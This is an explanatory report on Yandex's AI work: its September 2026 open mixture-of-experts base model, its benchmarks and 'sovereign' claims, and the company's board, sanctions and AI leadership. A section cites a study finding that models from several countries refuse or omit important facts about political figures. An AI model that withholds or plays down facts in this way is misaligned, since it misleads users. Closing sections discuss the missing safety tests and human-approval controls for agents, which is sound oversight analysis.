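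Alice AI Search, in use since July 2026, combines the assistant with search, Yandex's oldest product. An experiment by Lialikova and colleagues shows the benefit of this combination. On short factual questions, a smaller model with access to search did much better than a larger model without it. But search also brings in irrelevant pages. When the researchers gave such pages to a model trained on long documents, its score on factual questions fell by 30–40%. After they added training examples with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%.

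Yandex released its latest open model on 21 September 2026. It is a base model, which continues text and needs further training before it can serve as an assistant. According to CNews, Yandex called it an experimental version for testing design choices for a future reasoning model, which is meant to power Alice AI's agents.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Terms | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM-100B | June 2022 | 100 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Generating text |
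| YandexGPT 5 Lite | 2025 | 8 billion | Open weights, monthly limit on output | Fast answers, further training |
| Alice AI LLM | October 2025 | 235 billion, 22 billion active | Closed | Alice AI and cloud customers |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base | September 2026 | 80 billion, 3 billion active | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Research, building other models |

### How to read "80B-A3B"

In the name AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base, "80B" means 80 billion parameters in total, and "A3B" means about 3 billion are active for each token. "Base" refers to the stage of training. In its opening sentence, CNews wrongly gave 80 billion as the number of active parameters.

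The two numbers differ because the model uses a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters on every token. In Yandex's model, each of the 48 layers contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks ten of them for each token. Each layer also has one expert that processes every token, so a layer uses 11 of its 513 experts per token, about 2%. The active share of the whole model is higher, just under 4% (3 ÷ 80), because other parts, such as those that relate a token to earlier text, always run.

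The number of active parameters largely determines how much calculation each token needs, and the total number determines how much memory the model needs. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs about 160 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, though it does roughly as much calculation per token as a 3-billion-parameter model. Alice AI LLM activates 22 billion parameters per token, about seven times as many.

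### Is the new model "sovereign"?

Yandex told CNews that it had developed the model from scratch without third-party foreign components. RT's *«Яндекс» создал суверенную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation* (2026) called it "sovereign" in the headline, and Москва 24's *Яндекс" разработал собственную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026) reported that Yandex was presenting it as fully sovereign.

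Yandex built Alice AI LLM by taking Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and training it further on several trillion tokens with an emphasis on Russian. Alibaba had therefore paid for much of the early training, and Yandex inherited Alibaba's choices of data and design.

Yandex trained its September 2026 model from random initial weights on about 18 trillion tokens. Development took about six months. The model is Yandex's own in this sense, and Lialikova and colleagues claim no more than that. They describe it as "trained from scratch" and openly state what they borrowed.

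Yandex borrowed much of the model's design from Chinese developers. It started from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which also comes in a version with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Three-quarters of the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier text, use a method from Moonshot AI's Kimi models. The way information passes between layers also comes from Kimi, and the method for spreading work among the experts comes from DeepSeek. The training software uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. For training data, Yandex used public collections of mathematical reasoning and had unnamed "strong models" write solutions to programming problems.

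The phrase "without foreign components" is therefore wrong if taken literally, but some of the borrowings make Yandex more dependent than others. Moonshot and DeepSeek cannot take back the methods they have published, and developers everywhere copy such methods. Foreign processors are harder for Yandex to replace.

Yandex's own experiments also suggest that its contribution was substantial. The researchers trained four versions of the model on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one set of changes at a time to the Qwen3-Next design. The average score across several groups of tests rose from 63.0 to 67.0 with the new data, then to 68.6 with the new architecture and to 69.1 with new training settings. Almost two-thirds of the gain came from the data, although adding the changes in a different order might have divided it differently.

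Much of that data came from Russian and English pages in Yandex's search index, including pages that its search returned for users' queries. When the researchers looked for pages that answered their factual test questions, they found more than 60% were missing from the training collection, either because Yandex had never gathered them or because its filters had removed them. They doubled the raw collection and loosened the filters.

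They also rewrote useful pages in several styles, because a model learns a fact better from varied wording than from repetition. In one example, a sentence about Peter the Great founding Saint Petersburg becomes a tour guide's remark on a riverboat. This work would have been much harder for a company without a search engine.

### Yandex's own comparisons

Yandex usually compares its commercial models by showing judges two answers and counting how often they prefer each. These are its published results:

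| Yandex model | Compared with | Yandex's model better |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Previous Yandex model | 67% |
| YandexGPT 5.1 Pro | Previous Yandex model | 58% |
| YandexGPT 5.1 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 56% |
| Alice AI LLM Flash | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, business tasks | 56% |
| Alice AI LLM Flash | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, dialogue | 73% |

The first figure comes from Yandex Cloud's *YandexGPT API*, and Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology centre, relayed the figures for version 5.1. If there are no ties, 56% is a modest lead, since 50% would mean equal quality. The choice of comparison models also matters. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August 2025, so GPT-4.1 was already a generation behind when Yandex announced its win. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model built for low cost.

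Yandex has published much more about the September 2026 model. Lialikova and colleagues ran it against other base models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, with 120 billion. The scores are percentages:

| Test | New Yandex model | Alice AI LLM base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Nemotron-3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebFacts (facts, Russian) | 86.5 | 86.2 | 83.2 | 72.8 |
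| HardMultiQA (harder facts, Russian) | 67.9 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts, English) | 79.0 | 84.0 | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, English) | 91.1 | 72.6 | 80.7 | 84.8 |

This is a strong result for a model with so few active parameters, but its strength in factual knowledge is clearly in Russian. On English trivia, it scores more than ten points below both foreign models and five points below its predecessor.

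Yandex wrote both Russian tests. It took their topics from search queries, questions put to Alice, and encyclopedia pages that often appear in its search results, so the tests cover the kind of knowledge that Yandex selected for training. This gives Yandex's models an advantage, though the choice of topics is reasonable for a company serving Russian users. However, Yandex excluded the pages it had looked up for the test questions from the final training data, and it released both tests, so others can check the scores.

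On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 96.7%, level with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, but this is a "pass@32" score, which counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt would score about 97% (1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97). Researchers use the measure to find out what further training might bring out of a base model, whereas a user normally sees one answer. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model solved 82.9% of problems within eight attempts and 60.4% on a single attempt.

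### Outside evidence and the leading models

There is little independent evidence of how well the model performs. Монахова reported in *Alice AI от Яндекса вошла в число главных мировых релизов недели* that the model had appeared in a list of the week's main AI releases and that people at Google DeepMind had noticed it. This shows interest abroad but does not test the model's performance.

Yandex's comparisons include none of the strongest models of late 2026, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The closest comparison is an internal test of 600 tasks that require a model to use software tools. An early version of Yandex's model, after some additional training, scored 48.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 77.8% and the Chinese model GLM-5 scored 80.1%. Some of the tasks were faulty, and Yandex later improved its model's training for such work, so the gap of about 30 points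 may have narrowed. However, other models have since overtaken both GPT-5.2 Thinking and GLM-5. Yandex is competitive among compact base models, especially in Russian, but it has not shown that it can match the leading assistants.

Sber, the Russian bank that once held Yandex's golden share, has published the weights of a larger model than Yandex's open one. Sber's model has 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active, according to its model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*.

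### Political questions

A high score on Russian facts does not show how a model handles facts that the Russian state disputes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels et al., 2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia with questions about political figures in the six official UN languages. It counted outright refusals separately from answers that omitted or played down important facts. It found both in models from every group, mostly in answers that the developer's home audience would see.

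This fits the history of Yandex's news page, where the list of permitted outlets mainly affected Russian readers. The study measured the models' answers but not the reasons for them. A refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter added by the company. www1.ru reported that the tuned version of YandexGPT 5 Lite has "basic ethical settings" that customers can adapt, while the base version needs additional training.

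Researchers can now examine part of this by downloading the September 2026 base model and questioning it without Alice's filters. They would still have to allow for gaps in its training data. Many of the pages came from Yandex's search index, so anything missing from the index was less likely to reach the model and could be absent from its answers even without a filter.

### Safety tests

The technical report on the September 2026 model covers facts, school subjects, medicine, law, mathematics, programming, long documents and the use of software tools. It includes no safety tests, such as tests of whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, whether it deceives users, or whether it stays within its instructions when it acts as an agent. Yandex's 2024 product announcement for YandexGPT 3 included a short passage on responsible AI.

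Testing before release is more important for the open model than for Alice AI, because Yandex can change or withdraw Alice AI if a problem appears but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Yandex also trained the open model on software engineering and tool use so that others could turn it into an agent. After the same additional training that Yandex gave the models it was compared with, it solved 54.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The case for testing is somewhat weaker because the model is well behind those that cause the most concern. Testing its refusals would also reveal little about Alice AI, because a base model is not a finished assistant.

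## Who has run Yandex and its AI since the sale

Artem Savinovsky has headed Yandex since the sale. He is both chief executive of the parent company and general director of Yandex LLC, posts that Volozh and Bunina once held separately, but he has less personal power than Volozh had. An investment fund owns most of the company and nominates most of its directors, and the managers in charge of Alice AI came from the search engine.

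### Artem Savinovsky

Savinovsky studied economics at Moscow State University and worked as an auditor at Ernst & Young. He joined Yandex in 2008 to oversee financial reporting and planning, and also worked on the Nasdaq listing and the strategy for the taxi business. In May 2016 he took over media services, including the film service KinoPoisk, Yandex Music and the Yandex Plus subscription. He kept that job when he became general director of Yandex LLC on 15 April 2022, as Interfax reported.

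Savinovsky also became chief executive of IPJSC Yandex on 23 April 2024, a few weeks before the first stage of the sale, according to Interfax's *Artyom Savinovsky named CEO of IPJSC Yandex*. Yandex lists him as head of both companies and of its Plus and Fintech business group, which covers entertainment and financial services.

In July 2026, rb.ru's *Новая глава Яндекса* (2026) reported a merger of AI teams and a new head of search, but not a new chief executive. The title can give the impression that the chief executive has been replaced because *glava* means both "head" and "chapter", so it can be read as either "Yandex's new head" or "A new chapter for Yandex".

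Savinovsky's authority comes from the positions he holds. Volozh's came from his positions and from his 45% of the votes. The terms of the 2024 sale prevented any one manager from receiving more than 5% of the company.

### The board

IPJSC Yandex formed a board of nine in 2024. Russian Search News (2024) reported which body had nominated each director, and Yandex's own list gives their status:

| Director | Nominated by | Status | Other work, past or present |
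|---|---|---|---|
| Artem Savinovsky | Managers' Fund | Chief executive | Head of Plus and Fintech |
| Svetlana Yachevskaya | Managers' Fund | Independent | Lawyer |
| Alexander Chachava (left November 2026) | Consortium.First | Non-executive | Founder of the venture fund LETA Capital |
| Pavel Dengin | Consortium.First | Non-executive | Deputy head of Infinitum, a depository for investment funds |
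| Anton Sychev | Consortium.First | Non-executive | Finance director of Litasco Middle East |
| Alexander Ivlev | Consortium.First | Independent | Former managing partner of EY in Russia and nearby countries |
| Alexey Yakovitsky | Consortium.First | Independent | Director of Yandex N.V., 2019–2024 |
| Evgeny Yakushkin | Consortium.First | Independent | Consultant, formerly at McKinsey and Microsoft |
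| Andrey Betin | Public Interest Foundation | Independent | Head of the organisation "Russia – Country of Opportunities" |

Consortium.First, the fund that bought Yandex, nominated six of Yandex's nine directors, enough to win any ordinary vote. Yandex's senior managers own 35% of the fund, more than any other investor, and nominate two more directors through the Managers' Fund. The three directors whom Yandex calls "non-executive" have ties to outside investors. Chachava was himself an outside investor, Dengin's employer belongs to the investor Pavel Prass, and the third director has ties to Litasco, Lukoil's trading arm. The managers therefore have a strong position but no majority of their own, so much depends on how the fund's investors settle their disagreements.

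The Public Interest Foundation nominated only one director, Betin, whereas under the 2019 arrangement it had nominated two of twelve. Betin runs an organisation created on Putin's initiative to find and train future managers and officials. He may be independent of Yandex's owners and managers, but not necessarily of the state. The foundation's greater power is its veto over anyone who wants more than 10% of the ordinary shares.

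Yandex divides its services into business groups. Savinovsky runs one of them himself, but Alice and the language models were developed in another, Search and Advertising Technologies, so he controls AI mainly as chief executive, through other managers' budgets and appointments.

### EU sanctions on Alexander Chachava

Chachava was the largest outside investor in Consortium.First in 2024, with 25% of the fund. On 16 November 2026 the EU sanctioned him, and he left Yandex's board the same day. Kommersant's *Александр Чачава покинул совет директоров «Яндекса»* (2026) put his stake in Yandex at 19.69%, which would match a 25% share of the fund if the fund held about 79% of the company.

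Chachava was one of 12 people and 101 organisations that the EU listed that day. The Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026) said the general reason was their role in financing Russia's war and supporting its "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. Chachava himself appears to have been listed because of a different company, Ozon, one of Russia's largest online retailers. Xinhua's *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list* (2026) reported that the list included a person controlling a majority stake in Ozon. Vedomosti's *ЕС усилил санкционное давление на российскую электронную торговлю* (2026) named Chachava as the Ozon investor on the list and presented the decision as pressure on Russian online shopping.

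The description "majority stake" is doubtful. According to Kommersant's *EUobserver* (2026), Chachava had owned 34.95% of Ozon and had given it up the week before. He had also passed his stake in the games company My.Games to its managers. Together the assets were worth more than 320 billion roubles. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that he expected the sanctions.

Until that month, a Yandex director who held nearly a fifth of the company also owned more than a third of Ozon, which competes with Yandex's marketplace.

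Yandex replied that the change in the board did not affect its operations or strategy, and that its managers were running it as usual. It also said the sanctions on Chachava did not extend to the parent company or its subsidiaries. This is plausible, because Chachava held less than a fifth of Yandex and had no management post, so he had much less control than Volozh did when the EU sanctioned Volozh in 2022.

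However, the EU had already sanctioned part of the group for other reasons. Meduza (2026) reported in July that the sanctions covered Yandex Bank, 93 other banks and the Moscow Exchange, where Yandex's shares trade.

### A 6.8% stake changes hands

Another large holding changed hands the same month. Alexander Kalin, a former head of the brokerage Alor Broker, had acquired a stake in Yandex in the summer of 2025. Vedomosti's *У 6,51% уставного капитала «Яндекса» сменился владелец* (2026) reported on 25 November that he had lost control of it. The stake represented 6.8% of the votes and 6.51% of the capital, which implies that about 4% of Yandex's capital carried no votes.

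On 1 December, CNews named the buyers as Olga Bulantseva and Andrey Mordavchenkov. Each holds 26% of a company called Sozidanie, which controls the stake through two other companies and two asset managers, TKB Investment Partners and Progressive Investment Ideas. Bulantseva and Mordavchenkov have an agreement on how to run Sozidanie, and their combined 52% lets them direct all 6.8% of the votes, although it corresponds to only about 3.5% of Yandex.

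Asset managers often hold shares for clients, so the people who control these votes may not be those who would profit if the share price rose. The stake is below the 10% limit, so the buyers did not need the Public Interest Foundation's consent under that rule.

### Who directs the AI

Alexey Gusakov led the work that produced YandexGPT. He joined Yandex in 2015 and a year later developed its first neural network for search, which became the basis of Palekh. He then ran the Alice team and coordinated work on voice technology, which Yandex also uses to translate videos in its browser. Yandex also released the image generator YandexART under his leadership.

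Gusakov later became technical director of the whole Search and Advertising Technologies group, according to AK&M's *A.Gusakov became the technical director of the Yandex Search and advertising Technologies* (2026). His job covered Alice, smart devices, the browser, maps and the team that develops generative models. The article is dated 11 March 2026 but cites Yandex's 2024 results as the latest, so the promotion probably happened a year earlier.

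Alice AI's products had a shared technical director, but according to CNews' *«Яндекс» объединяет команды вокруг «Алисы AI» и назначает нового руководителя «Поиска»* (2026), several independent parts of Yandex were developing them for different services. In such an arrangement, the smart speaker and browser teams might each build a way to book a restaurant table, and an improvement to one would not reach users of the other.

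On 2 July 2026 Yandex announced that it would merge these teams under Dmitry Timko to shorten the path from an idea to a release, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» перестроил управление вокруг «Алисы AI» и сменил руководителя «Поиска»* (2026). Timko also took over assistants for lawyers, accountants and customer support, whose subscriber numbers were growing at triple-digit rates, though possibly from a small base.

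Alexander Popovsky took charge of search, with the Russian and international teams combined under him. Yandex changed the technical directors in September, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» назначил новых технических директоров «Алисы AI», «Поиска» и «Умных устройств»* (2026). These were the main posts after both sets of changes:

| Manager | Post | Earlier work at Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitry Timko | Head of Alice AI | Led an overhaul of search |
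| Ekaterina Serazhim | Technical director of Alice AI | Technical director of search |
| Alexander Popovsky | Head of search | Ran strategic areas and mass-market products |
| Andrey Tertyshnikov | Technical director of search | Developed search infrastructure |
| Alexander Yakovlev | Technical director of smart devices | Developed apps and devices that use Alice |

Both of Alice AI's new leaders came from search, as Gusakov had. Serazhim had led the effort to add AI-written answers to search results, so she had already run a language model in a product with a very large audience.

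One of Serazhim's two main tasks is to develop a single reasoning model. Yandex's latest open model was an experiment for this kind of system. The Alice AI team shares the work on the reasoning model with a separate research and development team, so the July merger did not put all of Yandex's model development under Timko.

Her other task is the "harness", the English word Yandex uses for the software that turns the model into an agent. A language model by itself only produces text. A harness gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a browser or a calendar. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model then produces the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the harness stops it. A good harness can make a model more useful without retraining, but it cannot fully make up for a model that chooses the wrong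 tool or misreads the result.

### Money, chips and data centres

Yandex can afford to spend more on AI, though still far less than the leading American companies. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 410.6 billion roubles, 12% more than a year earlier, according to CNews. Operating profit rose 16% to 61.4 billion roubles. Adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, with some items excluded) rose 12% to 87.8 billion roubles, or about $1.1 billion at the mid-November exchange rate.

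EBITDA in the personal services segment fell 46% because of spending on AI and music. The two are not reported separately, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from AI. Savinovsky has overseen the music service since 2016. Online shopping and delivery were still losing money, so other businesses had to pay for both those losses and the new investment. Revenue growth had also slowed from 37% in 2024.

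In an interview with the radio station Business FM, Valery Stromov estimated that Alice AI receives 20 to 30 times less investment than its Western competitors, according to the headline of *Валерий Стромов* (2026). He said this forced its developers to look for creative solutions. The estimate is hard to check without knowing which competitors he meant and whether he counted data centres as well as research.

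Some of Yandex's technical choices fit his description, such as starting Alice AI LLM from Alibaba's Qwen and using a mixture of experts in the open model. But companies with far larger budgets also use mixtures of experts, so a shortage of money is not the only reason to use them.

Money alone would not close the gap, because American export controls have barred sales of Nvidia's most powerful processors to Russia since 2022. Processors that Yandex buys through intermediaries are likely to cost more and come with less support. If Yandex switched to another manufacturer, it would have to rewrite some of its CUDA-based training software.

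The war also threatens the computers that Yandex already has. In October 2026 drones attacked data centres in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. The company had lost a safer data centre, in Finland, which stayed with Yandex N.V. in the 2024 sale.

### Risk and responsibility

Business FM introduced Stromov's interview by mentioning that week's fears that ChatGPT and Anthropic's AI were almost out of control. The station added, without attributing the claim to Stromov, that Russian AI did not have this fault. A less capable model may well be less dangerous, but that does not show that its developer can control it. Ten days later Yandex released its open model with a technical report that contained no safety tests.

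The work on agents makes such tests more important. An assistant that only answers questions can mislead a user, but an agent can also send a message, spend money or delete a file. A developer can set the harness to restrict which tools the model may use and to require a person's approval before the model acts. Serazhim is now responsible for that software at Yandex.
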